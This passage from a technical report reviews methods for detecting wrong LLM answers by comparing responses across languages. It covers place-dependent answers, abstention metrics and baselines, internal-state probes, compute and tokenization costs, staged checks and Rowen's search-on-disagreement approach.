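Developers can run the same test on short answers before they set a threshold. Any conflict the program reports between an answer and its own round-trip translation is a false alarm. The program can avoid many of these without a judge by converting dates and units to one format and looking up alternative spellings of names. The instructions can also fix the level of detail, such as by asking for the state and not the country. If two answers differ only in how specific they are, the program should treat them as compatible. Loosening the match further risks hiding real conflicts, so a rule that accepts "Maharashtra"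 for "India" should still reject "Kerala" for "Maharashtra".

### Answers that depend on the place

The right answer to some questions depends on the country. Mor-Lan and colleagues collected 44 such questions, including the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year, and had annotators answer them for 49 places. A model that gives different emergency numbers in Hindi and French may be correct in both languages.

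When the correct answer depends on the user's location, agreement across languages can be a sign of error. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models such questions in eleven languages other than English. Half the responses included the answer for the United States, although it was correct for only 26% of the combinations of question and place. In 6.5% of responses, the US answer replaced the local one entirely. If a model gives 911 as the emergency number in every language, its answers agree perfectly, so it will not abstain and a user in India will get the wrong number.

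The language of a question also does not reliably show where the user is. French is an official language in 29 countries, and a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Buenos Aires. A system also cannot assume that a model answers questions about a country best in the local language. Soegeng and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.9% in Spanish and 52.7% in English on questions about everyday life in Spain, but 4.2% in Amharic and 40.7% in English on such questions about Ethiopia.

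Researchers disagree about whether answers to medical questions should vary by language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) describes two positions. The first is that medical truth doesn't depend on language, so a different answer in another language is an error. Most multilingual medical tests assume this, because their makers translate the questions and keep the original answers. Supporters stress safety, since a patient who gets worse information in Hindi than in English may come to harm.

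The opposing view is that a correct answer can depend on the patient's health system and culture. For osteoporosis, US guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that has about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with more than fifty. Bui and colleagues also describe a chatbot for women in India that lost marks on a health benchmark partly because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

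They asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States chose consistency, compared with 19% of anthropologists. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested which approach serves patients better.

The survey tied adaptation to the language of the question, which makes the two positions look further apart than they need to be. A German speaker who lives in Texas may need US guidance written in German, and neither of the main options allowed for that. If the question names the country, that country's guidelines should be the same in every language, and both sides can treat a difference as an error. How a drug works shouldn't vary even between countries.

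Naming the country therefore separates local truth from error. Take an invented model that gives three different dates for the end of the tax year:

| Language | No country named | "In India", if only the place was unclear | "In India", if the model is wrong in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 April | 31 March | 31 March |
| Hindi | 31 March | 31 March | 31 March |
| French | 31 December | 31 March | 31 December |

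The original answers fit Britain, India and France. Once the question specifies India, all three should be 31 March, and any difference that remains needs another explanation. The system can also keep the language fixed and change the country. A model that answers 31 December for every country isn't using the country, even if its answers agree across languages.

The question itself has to name the country, because telling the model the user's nationality isn't enough. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, describe a British user who asks an ambiguous question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They gave three open models everyday questions in eight languages and measured agreement across languages with a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts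 each invalid reply as a separate answer. Telling the models the user's nationality raised kappa only from 0.31 to 0.32 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma 2 27B. Even Gemma's answers matched the stated nationality only 58% of the time.

Resck and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the answer they gave in the most languages. This raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10 when no nationality was stated, but Llama 3.1 8B became worse at following a stated nationality, and its matches fell from 49.9% to 43.1%. The researchers don't recommend consistency for questions about local matters when the user's identity is unknown, since adapting to the language is often appropriate.

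Naming the culture in the question seems to work better. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better on English questions that named the culture than on questions in the local language that didn't, and the difference was larger for small models. The answers also became more stereotypical, so this test suits laws and phone numbers better than customs, on which people in one country may differ.

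A system has to recognize which questions have answers that depend on place. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this that leaves the final judgment to a person. In English and Spanish material on maternal health, it separates factual conflicts, such as different answers to "What is jaundice?", from cultural ones, such as different answers to "Who assists in childbirth?" An automatic system could ask a model whether the answer varies by country and, if so, ask the user which country they mean.

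### A diagnostic order

Each of these checks can also explain away a real conflict. If three checks each wrongly dismiss 10% of real conflicts, independently, together they will dismiss 27% (own arithmetic). A possible fault should therefore clear a disagreement only if correcting it makes the answers agree. The checks can run in this order:

1. **Translation.** Translate the question back from the language that disagrees, and try a second translator if the meaning has changed. If the translation is sound but the model is small or the language low-resource, ask again with the English wording added, in case the model misread the question.
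2. **Matching.** Put names, dates and units into one format, and check whether one answer is just more specific than the other. Use a judge model only for what remains.
3. **Place.** If the answer could vary by country, name the country and ask again in every language, including those that agreed.
4. **Ignorance.** If the answers still conflict, and repeated sampling doesn't bring them together, treat the question as one the model probably can't answer.

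## Comparison with confidence measured in one language

A disagreement that remains after these checks is evidence that the model can't answer the question reliably. But a confidence measure in one language may identify most of the same questions. Token probability requires no extra compute beyond generating the answer, and drawing six samples in one language takes about as much compute as asking in six languages.

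### What a fair test needs

A comparison has to apply each method to the same answers to the same questions. Duwal's pipeline, MKA, can replace an answer as well as withhold it, and his metric, effective accuracy, combines both effects in one number.

Each method should also use the same number of model calls, because extra samples alone can improve the decision whether to abstain. Six answers in six languages should be compared with six samples in the target language and with six in English. The settings for every method should be chosen using the same validation questions.

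A system that answers 20% of questions will usually give fewer wrong answers than one that answers 60%, even if both use the same signal. To compare methods fairly, a tester can either fix coverage (the share of questions answered) at the same level for every method or use a measure that summarizes performance across all thresholds.

Xue and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting as half. Suppose confidence is the number of languages, out of six, that support an answer. Three right answers have the support of 6, 5 and 3 languages, and two wrong ones have 5 and 2. Among the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has more support in four, equal support in one and less in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75 (own arithmetic).

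A risk–coverage curve instead plots the error rate among the answers shown against coverage, as the threshold changes. For the same five answers it has these points (own arithmetic):

| Languages that must support the answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how often the model is right, but the accuracy of the answers shown does. If a detector passes 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 92% of the answers shown are right when the model is right on 80% of questions, but only 56% are when it is right on 30% (own arithmetic). A detector can have the same AUROC in English and Bengali and still leave Bengali speakers with many more errors if the model is right less often in Bengali.

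Any method should also beat policies that ignore the question. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions, always answering has an abstain accuracy of *a* and always abstaining has one of 1 − *a*. At least one of these is 0.5 or higher, so a method that scores below 0.5 is worse than one of the two policies. A policy that ignores the question can also have a low calibration error. In *Shared Doubt*, a baseline that guessed at random, in proportion to how often Qwen3 8B had been right in training data, had an average calibration error of only 0.04 on open factual questions, although its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

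Tests in several languages have further pitfalls. Yeom and colleagues found that only 61.4% of a sample of answers were in the requested language, so a baseline meant to work in Hindi may be working in another language. They also checked 144 items from a professionally translated set of exam questions and found major defects in 38, including 23 whose options no longer matched the originals. Many of these would produce false disagreements in a check across languages.

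Scoring can also distort results. The ten models in that study were 19.8 points more accurate on English exam questions than on Hindi ones when scored by exact matching of the chosen option. The gap would have been 3.8 points under an automated judge, which accepted many wrong answers.

### Nine baselines and three controls

In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared their feedback procedure with nine other methods. Two use token probabilities, one raw and the other rescaled. A third uses the model's stated confidence, and a fourth trains the model with instructions. Another asks the model whether its answer is true, and another asks whether it needs more information. Of the remaining three, one decides in English for the other languages, one measures agreement among repeated samples, and one is a consistency check called Conflict.

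They also ran three controls with the same number of calls as their own procedure. Each collects three paragraphs of feedback, but writes them all in the language of the question, all in English, or in random languages. The questions came from machine translations of MMLU, a set of exam questions, and Hellaswag, a test of commonsense knowledge. These are the abstain accuracies, averaged over seven low-resource languages:

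| Language of the feedback | GPT-4, exams | GPT-4, Hellaswag | Aya-13B, exams | Aya-13B, Hellaswag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three related languages | 0.678 | 0.592 | 0.635 | 0.577 |
| Three random languages | 0.631 | 0.457 | 0.583 | 0.551 |
| English only | 0.617 | 0.421 | 0.599 | 0.527 |
| Language of the question only | 0.613 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.501 |

Using related languages gave the best results in all four columns. The improvement of up to 9.2% reported in the abstract is relative. On the exam questions, GPT-4's best score among the nine baselines was 0.621, when deciding in English, so the gain was 5.7 points (own calculation).

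Feedback in random languages performed about the same on average as the better of the two single-language controls. It was ahead by 1.4 and 2.4 points in two columns and behind by 1.6 and 2.1 in the other two. Related languages beat random ones by between 2.6 and 13.5 points (own arithmetic). With the number of calls held equal, the whole benefit therefore came from which languages the system used, not from spreading feedback over several.

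Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the three feedback paragraphs after translation into English. The paragraphs were similar in 252.7% more cases when the feedback was in a single language than when it was in several. English feedback was the most informative for questions in high-resource languages and the least informative for those in low-resource ones. This may be why the English-only control didn't do better, although translation may have hidden some differences between the paragraphs GPT-4 compared.

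In high-resource languages, methods that used only one language often scored higher than related-language feedback. On Hellaswag, agreement among repeated samples gave GPT-4 an abstain accuracy of 0.759, compared with 0.722 for related-language feedback. With Aya-13B, token probabilities alone scored 0.626 and related-language feedback 0.603. On the exam questions, GPT-4 scored almost the same with English-only feedback (0.789) as with related-language feedback (0.785). Related-language feedback scored highest only with Aya-13B on the exam questions, at 0.631, compared with 0.613 for stated confidence.

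Results were similar on Belebele, a set of questions about passages that contain the answers. Repeated sampling scored 0.814 in high-resource languages and 0.769 in mid-resource ones, compared with 0.791 and 0.745 for related-language feedback. But in low-resource languages, repeated sampling fell to 0.463, while related-language feedback scored 0.639.

Feng and colleagues also gave ChatGPT passages from English Wikipedia, translated into the language of the question. Even with these passages, related-language feedback still beat the baselines in six of the seven low-resource languages, by 6.9% on average.

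Related-language feedback has only a small advantage when scores are averaged over all languages. In figures that appear to come from Aya-13B on the exam questions, it scored 0.603 and repeated sampling 0.592 when each language counted equally. When languages were weighted by their number of native speakers, related-language feedback scored 0.615 and English-only feedback 0.604. A developer who serves mostly speakers of large languages would therefore gain about 0.01.

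### Always abstaining

For Aya-13B on the exam questions, Feng and colleagues report two more scores, both from earlier research. Reliable accuracy, R, is the share of the answers shown that are right. Effective reliability, E, is the share of all questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, with abstentions counting as zero. With coverage c, the two are related by

$$E=cR-c(1-R)=c(2R-1)$$

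In low-resource languages, related-language feedback had a reliable accuracy of 0.4474 and an effective reliability of −0.0289. Coverage was therefore about 0.27 (0.0289/0.1052), so out of 100 questions, the system gave about 12 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

With Aya-13B, the feedback procedure had an abstain accuracy of 0.635, so about 63.5 of every 100 decisions were correct. Of these, 12.3 were right answers shown and 51.2 were wrong answers withheld. The procedure also showed 15.2 wrong answers, so Aya-13B was wrong on 66.4 of every 100 questions and right on about 34. A system that always abstained would have a higher abstain accuracy, about 0.664. The derived figures are this report's own arithmetic.

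These steps use averages over seven languages, and dividing one average by another gives only an approximate coverage. The result for always abstaining doesn't depend on that division. If *a* is the share of questions the model gets right, the definitions imply that

$$\text{abstain accuracy}=(1-a)+E$$

Effective reliability is therefore exactly how far a method is above or below always abstaining, and this also holds for averages. As a check, the formula puts Aya-13B's accuracy between 0.33 and 0.37 for ten of the eleven methods whose two scores can be compared. The eleventh, stated confidence, gives 0.41, so its published scores are slightly inconsistent. A shortfall of 2.9 points is probably real, since random error on 5,600 independent questions is about 0.7 points (own arithmetic).

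Always abstaining gives an effective reliability of zero. In low-resource languages, all twelve methods in that comparison scored below zero. In mid-resource languages, only stated confidence and repeated sampling, both single-language methods, scored above zero, while related-language feedback scored slightly below. In high-resource languages, all three scored above zero.

A system that never answers isn't useful, so it is more useful to compare methods with similar coverage. The table gives results for Aya-13B on exam questions in low-resource languages. Coverage, the abstain accuracy of repeated sampling, and all values in the last two rows are this report's own calculations.

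| Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers shown | Abstain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in related languages | 27% | 44.7% | 0.635 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 24% | 38.8% | 0.61 |
| Feedback in random languages | 24% | 36.4% | 0.583 |
| Feedback in English | 31% | 38.8% | 0.599 |
| Token probability | 54% | 38.7% | 0.542 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | nearly 100% | 33.6% | 0.337 |
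| Always abstaining | 0% | none shown | 0.66 |
| Always answering | 100% | 34% | 0.34 |

When each method answered about a quarter of the questions, the answers given with related-language feedback were correct about six percentage points more often than those given with repeated sampling. This is better evidence for the procedure than its abstain accuracy, although more than half of the answers were still wrong. Related-language feedback had no such advantage in high-resource languages. There, 54.0% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 53.9% for repeated sampling, and effective reliability was also nearly the same.

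These extra scores aren't available for GPT-4, but the results of one baseline offer a clue. On Hellaswag, the instruction-based method had an abstain accuracy of 0.186 in Tamil and 0.160 in Malayalam. With every decision reversed, it would have scored 0.814 and 0.840, compared with 0.543 and 0.647 for related-language feedback. Over all seven low-resource languages, the reversed decisions would have scored 0.670, compared with 0.592 for related-language feedback (own arithmetic).

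The most likely explanation is that this baseline answered almost everything and GPT-4 was usually wrong. If so, always abstaining would also have beaten the feedback procedure. Scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options suggest that the scoring program could not read the format of some of GPT-4's answers.

Feng and colleagues found that their procedure tended to withhold correct answers in low-resource languages and show wrong ones in high-resource languages. They consider the extra caution desirable because the models make more mistakes in low-resource languages. That is reasonable if a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, but abstain accuracy weights the two errors equally.

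Individual decisions also depended on chance. When the researchers sampled the feedback three times at a high temperature, the system made the same decision all three times on 77% of exam questions and 82% of Hellaswag questions, averaged over six low-resource languages (own arithmetic). Voting over several rounds of feedback could make the decisions more stable but would require more calls to the model.

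### Voting over repeated feedback

CausalAbstain, a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues, uses such a vote. By their count, it makes ten calls per question when it uses three related languages and four calls when it uses only the question's language. The original feedback procedure makes five calls, and asking the model whether its answer is true takes two.

The table gives abstain accuracies averaged over eight languages, four of them low-resource. A few of the averages were calculated for this report. The simple checks are stated confidence, asking whether the answer is true, asking whether more information is needed, and Conflict.

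| Model and questions | Best simple check | Original related-language feedback | CausalAbstain, language of the question | CausalAbstain, related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, exams | 0.686 | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| GPT-4o, Hellaswag | 0.594 | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| ChatGPT, exams | 0.553 | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.567 |
| ChatGPT, Hellaswag | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.508 | 0.583 |
| Aya-13B, exams | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
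| Aya-13B, Hellaswag | 0.511 | 0.528 | 0.583 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.2, exams | 0.512 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.565 |
| Phi-4, exams | 0.531 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.547 |

The original procedure beat the best simple check in only four of the eight rows. With Llama 3.2 it scored 0.479, below all four simple checks and below the better constant policy. So its success with GPT-4 and Aya-13B in 2024 didn't extend to every model.

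CausalAbstain with related languages beat the simple checks in seven rows. The exception was ChatGPT on Hellaswag, where Conflict scored 0.595 and CausalAbstain 0.583. CausalAbstain usually used more calls than the simple checks. The comparison leaves out agreement among repeated samples, one of the strongest single-language methods in the earlier study.

With ChatGPT in low-resource languages, single-language methods scored higher than both multilingual ones. The stated-confidence method scored 0.596 on the exam questions and 0.603 on Hellaswag, while CausalAbstain scored 0.555 and 0.534, and the original procedure scored 0.471 and 0.503. But the stated-confidence method may have abstained on nearly every question. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.229 on the exam questions in high- and mid-resource languages and 0.456 in low-resource ones. The model answers fewer questions correctly in low-resource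 languages, so the higher score there probably comes from frequent abstention rather than good judgment about when to abstain.

The closest comparison between one language and several comes from Sun and colleagues, who kept the voting method the same on Hellaswag and changed only the language of the feedback. With ChatGPT, English feedback scored 0.588 and feedback in related languages scored 0.583. With GPT-4o, feedback in the language of the question scored 0.749 and feedback in related languages scored 0.754. These differences are too small to favor either method, and using related languages took ten calls instead of four. Only Aya-13B showed a clear gain, from 0.583 with feedback in the language of the question to 0.612 with related languages.

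CausalAbstain discards feedback that seems to have little effect. It measures how far three verdicts made without feedback are from an even split, and how far the feedback in each language moves them. If the shift is smaller than the distance from an even split in every language, the system uses only the verdicts made without feedback.

As described, this test can't change the final decision when the number of verdicts is odd, because the result always matches a simple vote over the verdicts made with feedback. To reverse the majority, feedback has to move the verdicts past an even split, so the change is always larger than the distance to the split. The system therefore never ignores feedback that reverses the majority in any language. If feedback doesn't reverse the majority in any language, both votes give the same result (own derivation).

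In the published results, that simple vote scored 0.6 to 2.3 points lower than the full method in the five combinations of model and questions with usable figures. If the description is complete, these differences come from sampling. The feedback itself seemed to help, because a vote over three verdicts without feedback scored 3 to 7 points lower than the full method.

### Detectors that read the model's internal state

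Most of these baselines use only the text a model writes. A developer with access to the model's internals can also train a probe to detect wrong answers.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, January 2026) tested hallucination detectors on four open Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and multiple-choice exam questions in all of these except Urdu. Their detector is a small neural network that reads the model's final layer when it produces the first token of its answer. The table compares English with Bengali, averaged over the four models. The Bengali figures are this report's own calculations from the reported percentage changes.

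| Questions | Model accuracy, English | Model accuracy, Bengali | Detector AUROC, English | Detector AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Science and technology exams | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

On short factual questions, the detector worked almost as well in Bengali as in English, although the models answered correctly less than half as often in Bengali. Datta and colleagues suggest that choosing between "right" and "wrong" is equally simple in every language, but writing the answer is harder in languages the model has seen less. On exam questions, which most research on abstention across languages uses, the detector was much weaker in Bengali.

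The detector also did better than two methods that compare repeated samples, including a form of semantic entropy. This comparison favors the detector because it was trained on 80% of the questions in each set, or about 2,000 labelled answers, while the sampling methods had no training. Semantic entropy also depended on embeddings to group answers by meaning.

The labelled training questions have to include some in the target language. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English questions about capitals, its AUROC was about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, close to chance (own arithmetic). Training on all five languages together raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.67. Two thousand labelled questions could be hard to collect in a low-resource language. A check across languages can start with none, but choosing its languages and threshold well also takes labelled questions.

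*Shared Doubt* (May 2026) had more success with a detector trained in one language. It trained a linear probe on French answers by Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using information from every layer of the model, and then tested the probe on five other languages. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on open factual questions.

| Method | AUROC, Spanish | AUROC, Russian | AUROC, Japanese | Calibration error |
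|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on French | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59–0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.12–0.19 |

The probe transferred well to Spanish and Russian but poorly to Japanese, where a probe trained on Japanese answers would have reached 0.87. None of the languages tested is low-resource, so the results give little evidence about transfer to Bengali or Yoruba.

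Token probability was about as good as the probe in Spanish and Russian and much better in Japanese. It needs no training and no extra model calls. Its calibration error was large, but a threshold chosen on validation questions can make up for that. Any cross-language check should have to beat this baseline, especially for short answers.

P(True) had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In Spanish, it tended to give right answers lower confidence than wrong ones. Its calibration error was close to Qwen3 8B's accuracy on these questions, which was only 12–18%. A method that gave every answer a confidence near zero would have about the same calibration error (own inference).

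How well P(True) works depends partly on the languages in the prompt. In October 2026, Yeom and colleagues independently varied the languages of the question, the answer and the request for a judgment, using six languages and ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On two sets of questions with free-text answers, ranking improved in nearly every model when the answer was in the same language as the question or the request. Calibration didn't improve. Average calibration error was between 0.27 and 0.37 on these two sets and on a third set of exam questions, where ranking was weakest.

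A comparison that leaves these languages mismatched would therefore make the single-language method look worse than it is. The best arrangement can differ between question sets, so testers should choose it using validation questions, as they would choose auxiliary languages for a cross-language check.

### Do other languages add anything?

The 2026 studies don't settle whether using several languages works better than using one. Datta and colleagues compared their detectors with repeated sampling. The main comparison in *Shared Doubt* covered a probe, a simpler probe, token probability, P(True) and stated confidence. Yeom and colleagues studied only P(True). None of these comparisons included agreement between languages or feedback in several languages, and the models were much smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

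Researchers could test directly whether disagreement between languages reveals errors that a good single-language confidence signal misses. This test matters most for false claims that a model repeats confidently in the user's language but not in others.

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers because their token probability is high, and 900 of them are right. It then asks the same questions in other languages, and the new answers disagree with 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the system withholds the original answers that met disagreement, 810 right and 60 wrong answers remain, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.9% (own arithmetic).

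The system could also have reached the same coverage by raising its token-probability threshold until only 870 answers remained. Using other languages improves on that simpler change only if the change would leave more than 60 wrong answers. To make the comparison fair, the tester should also use the same number of extra calls to sample repeated answers in the user's language, and count the errors that remain at 870 answers.

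## What the check costs and what to do after a disagreement

Checking answers in several languages multiplies the computation needed for every question, including the many on which the answers agree. The extra computation can be worthwhile if the system does something useful after a disagreement, and abstaining is only one option. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, first released in February 2024) describes Rowen, a method that searches the web when a model's English and Chinese answers conflict.

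The table shows how many calls each of four procedures needs for one question, before any search. I calculated these numbers from the published descriptions. Calls in the same round don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

| Procedure | Calls to the language model | Separate translations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in three languages | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| CausalAbstain, three languages, three samples | 22 | 0 | 3 |
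| MKA, six languages | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Rowen, six paraphrases | 26 | 0 | 4 |

The feedback procedure takes five calls: one for the answer, three for the feedback and one for the decision. Sun and colleagues count ten calls for CausalAbstain, but they probably leave out the verdicts. Their description implies 22 calls: one for the answer, three for verdicts without feedback, nine for paragraphs of feedback and nine for verdicts based on those paragraphs. If the model wrote each paragraph and its verdict in one reply, the total would be 13.

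MKA needs 12 translations, six of the question and six of the answers, but with Duwal's small translation model they take much less compute than 12 calls to a large model.

Rowen makes 26 calls to check an answer: one for the initial answer, one to write six paraphrases, and six each for English answers, translations into Chinese, Chinese answers and comparisons. Ding and colleagues report five or six calls per question, perhaps because they count a batch of parallel calls as one. An independent test in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) supports the higher count. With Llama 3.1 8B, Rowen averaged 28.7 to 42.1 calls per question on six question sets, including the calls that follow a search.

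Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill. Each round lasts as long as its slowest call. If 5% of calls are slow, independently of each other, a round of six calls has a 26% chance of including a slow one (own arithmetic).

The same number of calls can also cost more in some languages than in others, because providers usually charge by the token. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, learns its vocabulary from character sequences that are frequent in its training text. A common English word is therefore often a single token, while a word from a language with little training text usually takes several. The count also depends on the script, because many tokenizers start from bytes. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter but three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The Hindi word for "river",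 नदी, has three characters and takes nine bytes, compared with five for the English word. A tokenizer that has learned none of the multi-byte sequences in नदी would need nine tokens for it.

Suppose three of six languages need as many tokens as English and the other three need 2.5 times as many. Six calls, one in each language, then use as many tokens as 10.5 English calls (own arithmetic). The real ratios depend on the model's tokenizer, and a developer can measure them by running the tokenizer on a few hundred translated questions. The difference adds the most tokens in procedures that ask for a paragraph of feedback instead of a short answer.

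### Asking other languages only when in doubt

A staged check avoids many of the extra model calls. The system first scores its confidence in the answer in the user's language, using a measure that takes little compute, such as token probability. It shows the answers with the highest scores, withholds those with the lowest, and repeats the question in other languages only when the score falls in between.

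Suppose a check in six languages takes 18 extra calls per question, counting translations, and 30% of 1,000 questions fall in the uncertain band. Checking every question takes 19,000 calls, while a staged check that covers only the uncertain ones takes 1,000 + 300 × 18 = 6,400. The first stage has to use few calls, however. If it draws ten extra samples for every question, the total rises to 16,400, not much less than 19,000 (own arithmetic).

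*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) also uses a first stage that takes little compute to decide when to look up documents. The model answers once and gives a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold fixed on validation questions, the system keeps that answer and uses only one call. Otherwise, it retrieves five passages and asks the model again, for a total of two calls.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of a two-stage design, although its second stage asks a different model instead of a different language. The first model answers each question ten times. A small model then estimates how strongly each answer implies each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inconsistency score is 1 minus the average. The method accepts the answer if the score is below a lower threshold and marks it as false if the score is above an upper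 one. If the score falls in between, the second model also answers ten times, and the method decides by applying the same calculation across the two sets of answers.

The saving depends on how much of the benefit a developer wants to keep. Consulting Llama 3 70B as the second model raised the AUROC by at most 0.07 to 0.10. The table gives the share of questions that had to reach the second stage to keep part of that gain.

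| Share of the gain kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

A band of 30% would therefore have kept less than 70% of the gain on all three sets. With the TriviaQA figures and 18 extra calls per checked question, keeping 70% of the gain would take 8,740 calls per 1,000 questions, and keeping 95% would take 15,130 (own arithmetic). A check that uses other languages may need a wider or narrower band than one that uses a second model, so a developer has to measure how much of the gain each band width keeps for the check in use.

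Sending more questions to the second stage can make the result worse. When the second model was weaker than the first, as with Llama 2 13B checking Llama 3 70B, detection was best with an intermediate number of checks. The same could happen if the model is much weaker in the other languages than in the user's language, because answers in those languages would override a better signal.

Xue and colleagues also give a reason to use the extra calls on a second model. They trained neural networks to find the best possible score from repeated samples of one model, and existing scores were already close to it. Adding a second model made a better score possible, even when that model was the weaker of the two. A second model can also take less computation than asking in more languages. If all answers are equally long, ten answers from a 13-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as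 two from a 70-billion-parameter model, while asking the larger model in six languages takes six answers (own arithmetic).

In a staged check, the second stage cannot catch an error that the first stage has accepted. This makes no difference when the model confidently gives the same wrong answer in every language compared, because the comparison would not have revealed the error anyway. But the check also misses confident errors that answers in other languages would have revealed, because it skips the comparison.

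A developer can estimate the loss by sending a random 5% of the confident answers to the second stage. For 10,000 confident answers, that is 500 checks and 9,000 extra calls (own arithmetic). If the checks find many errors, the developer should move the band up, so that the system withholds more of the doubtful answers without checking them and uses the calls on more confident ones.

### Searching when the answers conflict

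Rowen starts with an answer that the model, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in the main experiments, reasons out in English. The model then rewrites the question in six ways, answers each version in English, translates each version into Chinese and answers it again. Finally, it judges whether each English question and answer mean the same as their Chinese counterparts. With k paraphrases, the score is

$$Z=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}C(P^{j},P_{T}^{j})$$

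where P^j is the j-th English pair, P_T^j is its Chinese counterpart, and C is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A high score means agreement, unlike in *SAC3*, where it means disagreement.

The best threshold for the language check was 0.6. With six paraphrases, the system therefore keeps the initial answer if at least four pairs match (own arithmetic) and otherwise searches the web. The model writes a search query for each paraphrase, reads the short extracts returned along with its earlier reasoning, and writes a corrected answer.

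The formula doesn't compare the initial answer, which the user would see, with any other answer. It also compares answers only between the two languages within each pair, so a model that answers three paraphrases with 1991 and three with 1992 still gets a perfect score of 1 if it gives the same answers in Chinese.

Ding and colleagues tested Rowen on TruthfulQA, whose questions elicit common misconceptions, and on 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require multi-step reasoning. A trained model scored the TruthfulQA answers. The table gives the percentage of final answers judged true or correct. LUQ measures uncertainty from repeated samples in one language. The second model was Qwen-Max.

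| What triggers a search | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ChatGPT alone) | 47.92 | 61.40 |
| LUQ, one language | 55.08 | 71.00 |
| Disagreement with a second model | 56.29 | 72.40 |
| Disagreement between English and Chinese | 57.39 | 74.00 |
| Both kinds of disagreement combined | 59.34 | 75.60 |

The language check did slightly better than the second model and the single-language method, but its lead over LUQ on StrategyQA is 15 questions out of 500, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points (own arithmetic). On TruthfulQA, the combined version's relative improvement over LUQ is 7.7% (own arithmetic). Ding and colleagues claim a 16.74% improvement over the best earlier method, but they compare the combined version with a debate between several copies of the model, which scored 50.83.

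These scores also combine the quality of the warning with that of the search and the correction. Ding and colleagues report that, after careful tuning, the combined version's warning alone classified 59.0% of TruthfulQA answers and 73.0% of StrategyQA answers correctly. If the initial answers were about as accurate as ChatGPT's usual ones, flagging every TruthfulQA answer would have been correct 52% of the time, and flagging none of the StrategyQA answers would have been correct 61% of the time (own arithmetic). The warning is informative but weak, and an abstention system would have to rely on it alone.

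When Ding and colleagues used other detectors to decide when to search, all did worse. Token entropy, for example, led to scores of 52.22 and 72.00, with searches on 59.0% and 26.5% of questions, while the combined version of Rowen searched on only 23.0% and 20.0%. The token method was at a disadvantage because its probabilities came from a small model, Llama 2 7B, rather than from ChatGPT, which had written the answers being judged.

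Paraphrasing the question accounts for most of Rowen's computation but little of its improvement. Checking only the original question in English and Chinese scored 55.34 on TruthfulQA and 72.00 on StrategyQA. This simpler check achieved about four-fifths of Rowen's improvement over ChatGPT alone, and it could take as few as four calls: the answer, the translation, the Chinese answer and the comparison (own arithmetic). With paraphrases, the score rose most when their number increased from four to six, and hardly rose beyond six.

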